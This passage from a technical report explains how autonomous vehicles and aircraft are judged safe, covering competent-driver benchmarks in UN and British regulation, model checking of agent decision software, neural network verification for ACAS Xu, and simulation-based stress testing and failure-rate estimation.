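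The other simulated driver reacts as soon as the sideways movement points to a collision, without waiting for 0.375 metres of drift. After a delay of 0.75 seconds, it brakes gently, at up to 4 metres per second squared, and increases this to 6 if the danger grows. It starts braking sooner than the first driver but brakes less hard. The table shows the results of all three tests for the same cut-in.

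| Gap at 0.375 metres of drift | Cut-in formula | Braking-only driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | System must avoid it | Preventable | Preventable |
| 9.5 metres | System must avoid it | Unpreventable | Preventable |
| 8 metres | Formula does not apply | Unpreventable | Preventable |
| 5 metres | Formula does not apply | Unpreventable | Unpreventable |

At 8 metres, a manufacturer could cite the braking-only driver to argue that the crash was unpreventable, while a critic could cite the anticipating driver to argue the opposite. Both would be using the regulation correctly, because it presents the two drivers as guidance. Under the regulation, automated systems are also expected to avoid some collisions that a person could not.

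These drivers cover only a small part of competent driving. The regulation applies them to three situations: a car cutting in, a car ahead leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly. Neither driver swerves or can help a tester decide whether a system should pass a broken-down van. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which could take effect in early 2027, keeps the competent and careful driver as a general concept. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply that concept and does not favor any one method.

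### Attentive drivers and average drivers

Real drivers sometimes look away from the road to check their phones. If the driver in the example did so for one second just as the other car began to cut in, the gap would shrink by a further 5.6 metres before the driver reacted. The driver would then need a gap of about 15.5 metres to avoid a crash, while an attentive driver would need only 10. A reference driver who always pays attention is therefore a stricter standard than a typical driver.

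Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has developed a reference driver of this kind. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, mentions one operator's comparison with an "ideal human driver" who is never distracted or tired. It suggests that this ideal driver may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions, but gives no results from the comparison.

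Crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a system can beat the average and still crash more often than an attentive driver. Suppose that attentive drivers drive 90 percent of all miles and crash once per million miles, while impaired or distracted drivers drive the other 10 percent and crash ten times per million miles. The average is then 1.9 crashes per million miles. A system that crashes 1.5 times per million miles would crash about a fifth less often than the average, but 50 percent more often than an attentive driver.

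A system that improves enough on the average driver would also beat the attentive driver. In this example, it has to cut the average crash rate by 47 percent to match the attentive driver. The 85 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes that the Department cites for Waymo's fleet would be more than enough. The true threshold depends on how much real driving is inattentive and how much more dangerous inattentive driving is.

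Unlike crash statistics, a comparison with a reference driver also usually leaves out how well the system avoids conflicts, because the simulation starts when a conflict appears, such as when a car begins to cut in. The simulation can show that the system responds as well as an attentive person, but not whether that person would have avoided the conflict by keeping a longer gap.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

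Engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. By this definition, a system is safe if it is free of unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) traces how this idea appears in UN, European, German and British law.

The likelihood of a harm, such as a collision with a pedestrian, depends on how often the car behaves dangerously, how much time it spends near pedestrians, and how often somebody prevents a collision that is about to happen. A developer can reduce the risk by improving any of these three factors. For example, the car could brake more reliably or avoid streets near schools at the end of the school day.

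Both UN Regulation 157 and the corresponding European regulation treat a risk as unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The competent driver is again the standard, but here it limits overall risk instead of testing each manoeuvre. Neither regulation defines risk itself, and Nolte and colleagues found it unclear how developers should count effects that accident statistics leave out.

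German law is less consistent. One provision implies that an automated vehicle must be as safe as human drivers, and another that it must be safer. A third requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out a hazard to life. Taken literally, this would keep every car off the road, including those driven by humans. Nolte and colleagues conclude that British law is the most consistent of the four, because it requires an "acceptably safe standard" and so allows some risk to remain.

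Total harm can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 100 people over some distance, 10 of them motorcyclists. An automated fleet covers the same distance and seriously injures 60 people, 20 of them motorcyclists. Serious injuries have fallen by 40 percent, so the fleet passes a test of total harm. But injuries to motorcyclists have doubled, probably because the cars often fail to detect motorcycles, which a competent driver looks out for.

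A system can also pass the narrower tests and do badly on total harm. For example, a car might avoid every preventable cut-in collision but brake hard for shadows, so that the drivers behind keep running into it. It would pass the cut-in tests, and it would never be at fault under a rule that blames whoever hits from behind. The crashes would still cause injuries that would not have happened with a human driver.

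The car behind the broken-down van shows the opposite pattern. If it waits all day, it obeys the traffic code and is unlikely to injure anyone, but no competent driver would stay there, and its passengers never arrive. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers have to balance safety against mobility. On their reading, the British Act implicitly recognises three kinds of harm: injury, breaches of traffic rules and inconvenience to the public. A regulator who counted all three could fault the waiting car for inconveniencing the public.

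### Britain's draft safety principles

British ministers have to apply these ideas when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a Statement of Safety Principles that aims to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

On 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft with ten principles. Vehicles should:

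- obey traffic law and the Highway Code
- stay under control at all times
- anticipate hazards and respond to them
- adapt to the road and the weather
- behave predictably
- improve road safety for everyone
- interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
- respond safely to the emergency services
- drive themselves only within the limits of their design
- suit the territory where they operate

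The last principle also applies when a company compares its system with human drivers. The human data should come from similar places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, which the Department considers higher than the average driver's. It describes this standard through behaviour because that is how people understood it. Participants in six public workshops could readily describe careful driving, but seldom used statistics or results to do so.

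Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department gave several reasons for leaving one out. British trials will be too small for some years to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. Collision rates vary between types of road, and police records in some areas have been unreliable. Collision figures also arrive after the vehicles are in use, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

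These are good reasons for not relying on a number at the start, but behaviour is a weaker guide to safety than the Department assumes in the draft. The Department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. But a vehicle could behave well in every test and still crash too often in situations that the tests left out. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the government to report each year on how automated vehicles perform.

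The wording also leaves much open to interpretation. One principle calls for "timely and contextually appropriate action" in response to hazards, which is no more precise than "reasonable care". ITS UK, which represents transport technology companies, raises this point in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). It supports the draft as a sensible foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence.

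CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transportation, argues that automated vehicles should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries, not just match careful drivers. It also wants the government to assess safety across the whole road network, because automated vehicles could add traffic and draw people away from public transport. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

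### Is a human driver the right benchmark?

Many people think that matching a human is too low a standard. The government asked for views in 2025, before it wrote the draft, and received 80 responses. Several argued that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, and compared the vehicles with trains and aircraft. Research by the consultancy DG Cities, which the Department for Transport cites, found that a standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support.

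The objection is strong against an average-driver standard, since that average includes drunk drivers, but weaker against the British draft, which excludes them. The Department adds that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent, and that many of the behaviours people suggested for it are already part of careful and competent driving. A higher standard would also take longer to meet, and people would meanwhile die in crashes that automated vehicles could have prevented.

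Whether delay leads to more deaths depends on which drivers the vehicles replace. The system that crashes 1.5 times per million miles would prevent 400 crashes over a billion miles if it replaced ordinary driving, which averages 1.9. If it replaced only attentive drivers, such as careful taxi drivers, it would add 500. The system would fail Britain's standard in both cases. Rejecting it protects the taxi passengers but gives up a benefit on roads where many drivers are drunk or distracted.

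A more basic objection is that comparison with people measures the wrong thing. Some respondents pointed out that there was no proven way to make the comparison before deployment because it would need so much data. They proposed that regulators first check whether the company had followed good design, testing and safety engineering practice, and compare its vehicles with human drivers later, once there were records from service. Checking the company's practice is feasible before deployment and makes sense as a condition for it, but is a poor substitute for the comparison because it can't establish how often the vehicles will crash.

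An average also doesn't show which road users bear the risk. MCIA's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a submission from the British motorcycle industry's trade body, warns that the technology still struggles to detect mopeds and motorcycles consistently. The draft tells manufacturers to avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to a group of road users. The fleet that doubled injuries to motorcyclists would surely breach that principle. But the draft gives no figure for deciding whether a smaller increase is disproportionate, such as a rise from 10 injuries to 12 while total injuries fell by 40.

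## Proofs about the choices the software can make

Once engineers have stated a rule precisely, they can sometimes prove that the software will never choose to break it. As long as its assumptions hold, the proof covers every run the software could produce, not just the situations somebody tested. The usual method, model checking, searches all those runs for a violation. No computer can search every state of an aircraft and the sky around it, so engineers first have to simplify the problem.

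### Separating the decision from the world

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) separate the decision-making software from the rest of the system. An unmanned aircraft's autopilot works with continuous quantities such as speed and bank angle, which can take infinitely many values. The decision-making software usually needs only true-or-false facts, such as whether the fuel has fallen below a threshold or whether another aircraft is approaching. A checker can search the combinations of these facts, while engineers test and analyse the autopilot and the hardware in the usual ways.

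The method needs a rational agent, which is computer scientists' term for a decision-maker with explicit reasons for its choices. The agent's beliefs are the information it has stored about itself and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Its goals are what it has to bring about, and its plans are rules for what to do given certain beliefs and goals. An intention is a goal for which it has already picked a plan. These words are labels for data in a program and don't imply that the program has a mind.

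The verification has four steps:

1. Engineers list every message that the sensors and other equipment could send to the agent.
2. They replace the outside world with a source of arbitrary messages. Each time the agent asks for information, the checker tries every possible combination of answers.
3. The checker follows each resulting run and tests the required property at every step. If the property fails, the checker prints the run that broke it, known as a counterexample.
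4. If engineers can show by other means that a sensor is accurate, for example, they add this as a stated assumption and derive a stronger conclusion.

The central safety property looks like this:

B(p → ◇bad) → ¬I p

B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends" and ¬ means "not". In words, if the agent believes that doing p will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend to do p.

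The guarantee covers the agent's decisions and not their effects. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for this limit. The first is that nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. The second is that people judge human operators by their decisions. For example, a pilot who considered all the available information and competently chose the safest option behaved safely, even if the information was wrong.

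The comparison with pilots is only partly convincing. A pilot who never looked out the window might sincerely believe the sky was empty, but an investigator would still blame them for a collision. The agent's requirements therefore have to cover how it gathers information as well as how it acts on it.

### An aircraft on a collision course

This example is simplified from *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011). An unmanned aircraft is flying near an aerodrome. A sensor unit signals to the aircraft's agent whether another aircraft is approaching head-on, and a navigation system signals whether the heading needs to change. The head-on rule in the Rules of the Air requires a right turn, but another rule normally requires left turns near an aerodrome.

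The engineers write the first rule as:

□(B approaching → B direction(right))

The formula requires that whenever the agent believes an aircraft is approaching head-on, it also believes its own direction is to the right. The formula allows no delay between the two beliefs, so the agent sets its direction first and then records the approaching aircraft.

Suppose the agent has this plan for when both messages arrive together: "Turn right to avoid the aircraft, then turn left onto the new heading." The checker tries all four combinations of the two messages. Three cause no trouble, and the fourth produces this counterexample:

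| Step | What happens | Believes an aircraft is approaching | Believed direction | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both messages arrive | No | Ahead | Holds |
| 2 | The agent turns right and records the approaching aircraft | Yes | Right | Holds |
| 3 | The agent turns left onto the new heading | Yes | Left | Fails |

Each turn obeys one of the two rules, but the plan gives neither rule priority. The engineers change the plan to: "Turn right to avoid the aircraft, and stay on the new heading until the aircraft has passed." They then run the checker on the whole program again, because a repair can break something else. This time the checker finds no run that violates the property.

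Although messages could arrive in any order for hours, the search ends because the agent has a finite number of distinct states and the checker abandons any branch that reaches a state it has already searched.

Webster and colleagues planted this mistake in their own program to see whether the checker would catch it, and it did.

### How a proven agent can still crash

Suppose that the sensor unit misses a small aircraft against a low sun. The repaired agent receives no warning, does not believe that anything is approaching, and flies into the aircraft. The property still holds, because it is an if-then statement whose "if" part was never true.

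A false belief about the agent's own aircraft can be just as dangerous. If a control surface jams, the agent may record that it is turning right while the aircraft flies straight on. The agent then has both beliefs in the formula, and the property still holds.

Engineers can extend a proof about what the software believes into a proof about what will happen by adding assumptions. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) do this in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* for a simulated robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. The checker proves that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The researchers then assume that the sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. From the checker's result and these assumptions, they prove that the robot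 will find the person. If they drop the assumption that the person stays still, the proof fails, because the person could move to a square that the robot has already checked.

The assumptions specify exactly what other engineers have to show about the equipment. But no real sensor is right every time, and a theorem that assumes perfect sensors gives no guarantee for one that is right 98 percent of the time. Dennis and colleagues therefore wanted to prove probabilistic statements, but had made only a first attempt.

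### What the Rules of the Air studies found

The 2011 study covered the two rules in the example and a third that forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission. Webster and colleagues first wrote a simple model of the aircraft's control system and checked it with SPIN, a widely used model checker. The model satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds. They then wrote a fuller agent with 44 plans in Gwendolen, a programming language for rational agents, and checked it with Agent JPF. Each check now took minutes or hours.

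Agent JPF is the slower check, but it searches the runs of the program itself, so engineers who install that program don't have to show that a separate model matches it.

The researchers also improved the agent's airmanship. If an approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn by the unmanned aircraft would make a collision more likely, so the improved agent turns left. This violates the original property, so the researchers replaced it with three, for an aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. The change was sensible, but a careless engineer could weaken a property in the same way to make a faulty program pass. The checker's results don't show whether a property was changed for a good reason, so someone has to review the properties as well as the results.

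*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship. For instance, the agent must have information on its fuel level before it starts to taxi. Several properties require it to keep requesting updates from air traffic control, the navigation system and other sources, which supplies the missing duty to look. Another, which nobody would write down for a pilot, requires it to stop attempting a mission it has already completed.

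Some of the formulas are weaker than the rules behind them. The researchers used a single formula for three separate rules about avoiding collisions:

□(B intruder → ◇B emergencyAvoid)

Whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency avoidance phase. This formula has no deadline and doesn't cover the turn, which a separate route planner works out. The researchers assumed that the planner, sensors and flight controls all worked correctly.

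#### An error that simulated flights had missed

One of the 23 properties required the agent to delete each fuel reading eventually, and the checker found a run in which it did not. The agent checked its fuel level at three points in a mission but deleted the reading at only two of them, so it could hold two different readings. It might then have used the old one and approved a route for which it had too little fuel.

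The error had not appeared in simulated flights because the researchers had always given the virtual aircraft enough fuel. They fixed it by adding one deletion to one plan. The checker had found the error in less than six minutes because it can stop at the first failure. To confirm the fix, it had to search every run, which took almost two hours.

#### A rule with a distance in it

A rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others can't be checked with arbitrary yes-or-no messages alone, so Webster and colleagues built a model with positions, speeds and headings. In the model, an intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft. They checked detection ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the unmanned aircraft never came within 500 feet of the intruder.

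At the longest range, the model gave a minimum separation of 1,129 feet, but a detailed flight simulator gave only 820. One likely reason was that the model aircraft changed heading instantly. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, still 109 too high. The rule held either way, but with the original error of 309 feet, a true separation of 400 feet would have appeared as about 700 and passed.

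The distances also made the check less general, because this model covers only one intruder on one course at a constant height, while the simpler method covers any sequence of warnings. Sogokon and colleagues point out that the 2011 study's proof establishes nothing useful about the aircraft if the model does not represent it faithfully. A mismatch between model and hardware also affected a more recent project on removing space debris, one of the cases in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Some of its 20 requirements, which covered matters such as choosing where to grasp an object, seemed satisfied in simulation but turned out to be beyond the limits of the physical equipment.

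### Satellites and cruise control

The Rules of the Air programs were written for research on verification, but Dennis and colleagues also checked software that a team had developed to move small satellites in low Earth orbit into formation. Each satellite had three thrusters with two fuel lines apiece, and its agent could switch lines if one broke. The developers had already tested the software on a physical test rig and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures.

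The checker still found gaps. In one, the agent had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that the agent had just repaired reported a new fault. The researchers added plans for these cases. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another error from the satellite work, in which a new order arrived during a repair and the satellite tried to go to two places at once.

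Dennis and colleagues report results for 11 properties of the satellites, including some about a leader that assigns positions to four others. Three of the results show how quickly the work grows, and all three assume that the satellite obtains a workable route to its position.

| Failures allowed | What the checker proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent will believe it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
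| One thruster | The same, provided that switching fuel lines cures the fault | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any of three thrusters | The agent will believe it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |

The last result is weaker than the second, although it took longer. The researchers could not check the stronger property for three thrusters in a reasonable time. A modern computer would be faster than the laptop they used, but each additional fault still multiplies the number of combinations.

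The cruise-control case combined two kinds of proof. Another team had used a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct and check mathematical proofs, to show that cars would not collide if they followed certain rules, including a formula for the safe distance to the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that followed these rules while trying to reach the speed limit, keep to the left and overtake slower cars. They proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only when it believes the change is safe. Their checker covered even contradictory inputs, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once.

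Together, the proofs show that the added goals do not make the agent break the safety rules. They depend on another part of the car calculating the safe distance correctly. If a programmer left out the distance travelled during a one-second reaction time, the calculated distance at 30 metres per second would be at least 30 metres too short. The agent would believe that it was safe when it was not, and the proof about its choices would still hold.

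### NASA's Remote Agent

Model checking had found errors in a spacecraft's decision software long before these studies. In the late 1990s, NASA developed Remote Agent, a program that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults without step-by-step instructions from the ground. It was due to control the Deep Space 1 probe for a short experiment.

In 1997 a team at NASA's Ames Research Center translated part of the program by hand into a model that SPIN could search. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the search found five concurrency errors, which are faults that depend on the timing of tasks running at the same time. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

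In one of the errors, a task checks whether an event has happened, finds that it hasn't, and prepares to wait for it. The fault appears only if another task signals the event in the brief gap before the wait begins. The first task then misses the signal and may wait forever.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Twenty hours later, the team noticed that the software had not shut down the ion engine as expected. The part that issued commands had stopped, although other parts were still running, according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space*. The cause was a deadlock, in which tasks wait for one another and none can continue. SPIN had found an error of the same form two years earlier, but this one was in a part of the program that the team had not modelled.

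The spacecraft was unharmed, and Remote Agent went on to meet all the experiment's objectives. JPL, which managed the mission, said in its statement *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* that the developers had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault. But a fault that occurs on average once in 3,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in that many runs. Conditions in flight can also make the sequence of events that triggers a fault more common than it was on the ground.

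The episode supports model checking as a way to find errors that testing misses. It also shows how easily a team can rely on a proof for code that the proof never covered. When a checker finds one error of this kind, engineers have reason to search the rest of the program for the same pattern.

### When the decision-maker is a trained network

A trained neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. It has no list of beliefs, goals and plans for a checker to inspect, so engineers cannot prove that it never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. They can still prove that its output has some required property for every input within stated bounds.

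The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues described these networks and a tool for verifying them in *Reluplex* (2017).

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the unmanned aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right turns, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft reach similar heights, which has nine. Each network has 300 hidden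 units in six layers. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

One property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying fast and almost directly towards each other.

#### How such a proof works

A much smaller network shows the method. Its only input, x, is the intruder's bearing, scaled so that the allowed range runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. It has two hidden units:

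h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

The margin by which the network prefers a turn to no alert is:

m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The engineers want to prove that m is positive for every allowed x. A quick method finds the range of each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives a lower bound for m of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that m is positive. This bound is too low because the two units can never both equal 1.

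The tool then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and m is at least 0.5. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and m is again at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the property for every bearing in the range.

With 300 units, each either passing on its total or giving zero, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Later tools calculate tighter ranges first, so they need fewer splits.

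Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks. They proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they tested it on. Under another property, "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Most of the networks they checked violated this property for some input, so these networks could rank every turn above no alert when there was little danger. The tool ran out of time on some of the harder problems.

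A proof of this kind does not show why the network gives its advice. It also covers only one piece of advice at a time, but an encounter involves a series of them. A network could avoid "clear of conflict" at every step and still alternate between left and right until the aircraft collided. To rule that out, engineers also have to model how the aircraft moves after each piece of advice and check the whole sequence.

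### How far the tools reach in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. Developers compare them each year in the VNN-COMP contest, and the leading tools now settle most of the ACAS Xu problems in seconds. By 2025, the contest's problems also included image classifiers and small transformers, the type of network used in language models.

Proofs about large networks usually cover a much narrower range of inputs. An engineer can define a head-on approach for an ACAS Xu network with a few limits on distance, angle and speed, but nobody has a comparable formula for every camera image that contains a pedestrian. Engineers therefore usually start from one image that the network classifies correctly, and prove that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. This rules out some errors on nearly identical images, but does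 not cover the same pedestrian in fog or from another angle. Language-model agents pose a similar problem, since no formula covers every way to word the same instruction.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, published in June 2026, describes one of the more ambitious attempts to go further. Researchers working on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and some aspects of how the whole system behaves as it moves. They also used simulation, because they only partly know how currents and other disturbances affect the vehicle. The report presents the choice of decision-maker as a compromise, because explicit reasoning is often easier to verify but trained networks usually cope better with large and complicated tasks.

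Designers can use a trained network to perceive and an explicit agent to choose actions. If a network measured the distance for the cruise-control agent, the proof that the agent accelerates only when it believes this is safe would still apply. Engineers would need separate evidence of how often the network gets the distance wrong in the places and weather where the car will drive.

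## Tests in simulation and on closed sites

Proofs leave engineers with figures they still have to measure, such as how often a camera network gets the distance to the car in front wrong. Tests can supply some of these figures. They also run the whole system, which can expose faults in how parts work together when engineers had only checked them separately. A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight without endangering anyone. A closed site, such as a test track, allows far fewer tests but uses real sensors, brakes and tyres.

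### Building a scenario test

Developers of driverless cars usually organise their tests around scenarios, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has written standards for most of the steps in this process.

A company testing a driverless taxi starts by describing its operational design domain, for which ISO (2023) provides a specification. The company might choose city streets with speed limits of up to 50 kilometres per hour, in any weather except snow. The tests can then leave out snow-covered streets, but they need to cover what the taxi does when snow begins to fall during a trip.

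The engineers then derive scenarios from crash records, traffic law, recorded drives and their own analysis of what could go wrong. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. To turn this scenario into tests, they set a range for the taxi's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance between them when the pedestrian appears. Each combination of values gives one test case. Under ISO (2025), a test case also needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result.

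The engineers should decide what result to expect before running the test, because it is tempting to excuse a failure afterwards. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 20.7 metres to stop, so it should stop in time if the pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead. If the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, the taxi will hit them at about 32 kilometres per hour even if it brakes perfectly. The engineers could accept that collision as unavoidable, or they could require the taxi to pass parked vans at 30 kilometres per hour, a speed from which it can stop in about 9 metres.

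A pass mark for one scenario does not limit how often the taxi causes harm overall. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) separates the risk within a single scenario from the average risk to society. It uses an example from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when no component has broken. An automatic emergency brake might stop the car for no reason, and the car behind might run into it. The example allows needless braking no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers cause 500 such collisions in a billion kilometres, the limit is one needless stop per 2 million kilometres, and no single scenario test can show that a car meets it.

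The last decision before running the tests is where to run them. ISO (2022) sets out a framework for motorway driving that divides test cases between simulation, closed courses and public roads. For the pedestrian scenario, the company might simulate thousands of variations and repeat a few dozen on a track, using a soft dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

### How much a set of tests covers

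Suppose that ten factors matter, such as speed, lighting, rain and the type of road user, and that the engineers divide each into five values. This gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A track team running 100 tests a day would need about 270 years to try them all. A simulator that takes 30 seconds per test would need about nine years on one computer, or three and a half days on a thousand. With five more factors, the thousand computers would need 29 years.

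Engineers can choose tests so that each value of one factor appears at least once with each value of every other, instead of testing every full combination. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in total. Each test covers 45 of these, and fewer than 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all. If an autonomous taxi always fails to detect cyclists in heavy rain, at least one of these tests will reveal it.

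The same tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions, such as a cyclist in heavy rain at night, because 50 tests can include at most 6,000 of the 15,000 combinations of three values. The tests also miss failures that occur between the chosen values, such as a fault that appears only at 44 kilometres per hour when the engineers test at 30, 40 and 50.

Tests of driving software need to cover easier cases as well as the worst case. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports experiments on eight autopilots which show that an autopilot can pass a critical test and fail a less critical one. For example, a car might brake for a pedestrian 20 metres away, but try to steer around one at 30 metres and hit them. In many other fields, engineers can save effort by testing only the worst case, because a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold a 10-tonne one.

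### Searching for failures

A search program uses the result of each simulated test to choose the next. If a self-driving taxi misses a pedestrian by two metres in one test and by half a metre in a second, the program runs more variations of the second test.

Adaptive stress testing is a search of this kind that looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The program controls the disturbances around the system, such as the movements of other aircraft. Its score has two parts:

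- At each step, it receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in situation s. Unlikely disturbances lower the score.
- At the end, it receives a fixed reward if the system failed. If the system did not fail, it loses d points, where d measures how far the run was from a failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. Suppose one failure requires a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another requires three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 20 each, or 1 in 8,000 overall. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first failure and −9.0 for the second. The program therefore scores the first higher, even though its one disturbance is rarer than any of the other three.

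#### Near collisions in the air

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which is in the same family as ACAS Xu and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search covered 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

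In one of these encounters, ACAS X issued an advisory to climb, and the simulated pilot took five seconds to respond. During that time the two aircraft crossed in height, so the pilot's aircraft began its climb from below the other and flew towards it. ACAS X later reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay made the correction too late. Other failures needed stranger circumstances, such as one aircraft turning unusually fast while the other descended steeply. Engineers have good reason to fix the first kind of failure, because an ordinary delay is enough to cause it.

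The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters, but this is not a collision rate, because the search deliberately chose bad disturbances in encounters that were already likely to end badly. It may also have missed failures in the other 82, so it does not show that they were safe. The same paper reports a separate simulation of almost six million encounters. With a later version of ACAS X, near mid-air collisions occurred in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS, the older system it was to replace.

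The paper also describes a version of the method that compares two systems. It runs both in parallel with the same random numbers and rewards the search when one fails while the other stays safe. A team could use this after a software update to look for failures that the old version would have avoided.

#### Collisions at sea

The number of failures found in simulation depends on the search program as well as the system being tested. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tested a ship's collision-avoidance software by letting a learning program steer two other ships nearby. The program caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases. Two other learning methods caused collisions in only 58 and 54 cases with the same software, so a better search might cause collisions in some of the 32 cases where the first program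 caused none.

Some of the 68 collisions may be weak evidence of flaws in the software. The program earned points for steering the other ships onto an intercepting course, and even a skilled captain might not escape two ships doing that. A penalty for abrupt changes of course made the ships' movements more plausible, but not necessarily common. Engineers would have to review each collision to decide whether a competent crew could have avoided it.

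### Estimating how often failures occur

Importance sampling uses deliberately difficult tests to estimate an ordinary failure rate. Engineers make dangerous scenarios more common in the tests than on the road, then give each failure less weight to compensate. With n tests, the estimate is:

pfs ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × Op(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

As before, I(xᵢ) stands for failure and Op(xᵢ) for how often the scenario occurs in real operation. The new term, q(xᵢ), is how often it occurs in the tests.

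Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in 1 of every 10,000 real scenarios, but in half of a company's tests of a driverless taxi. Each failure in a test with a pedestrian then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the company runs 1,000 tests and the taxi fails in ten of them, all with pedestrians, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 in a million. If the tests matched real driving, the company would have to run about 5 million scenarios to see ten failures.

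The method can also produce badly wrong estimates. In the example, ordinary scenarios make up nearly all real driving but only half of the tests, so a single failure in one of them has a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate from 2 in a million to about 2 in 1,000. If the tests leave out a dangerous scenario, weighting can't correct for the omission. The estimate also depends on how often each scenario occurs in real driving, which engineers often don't know.

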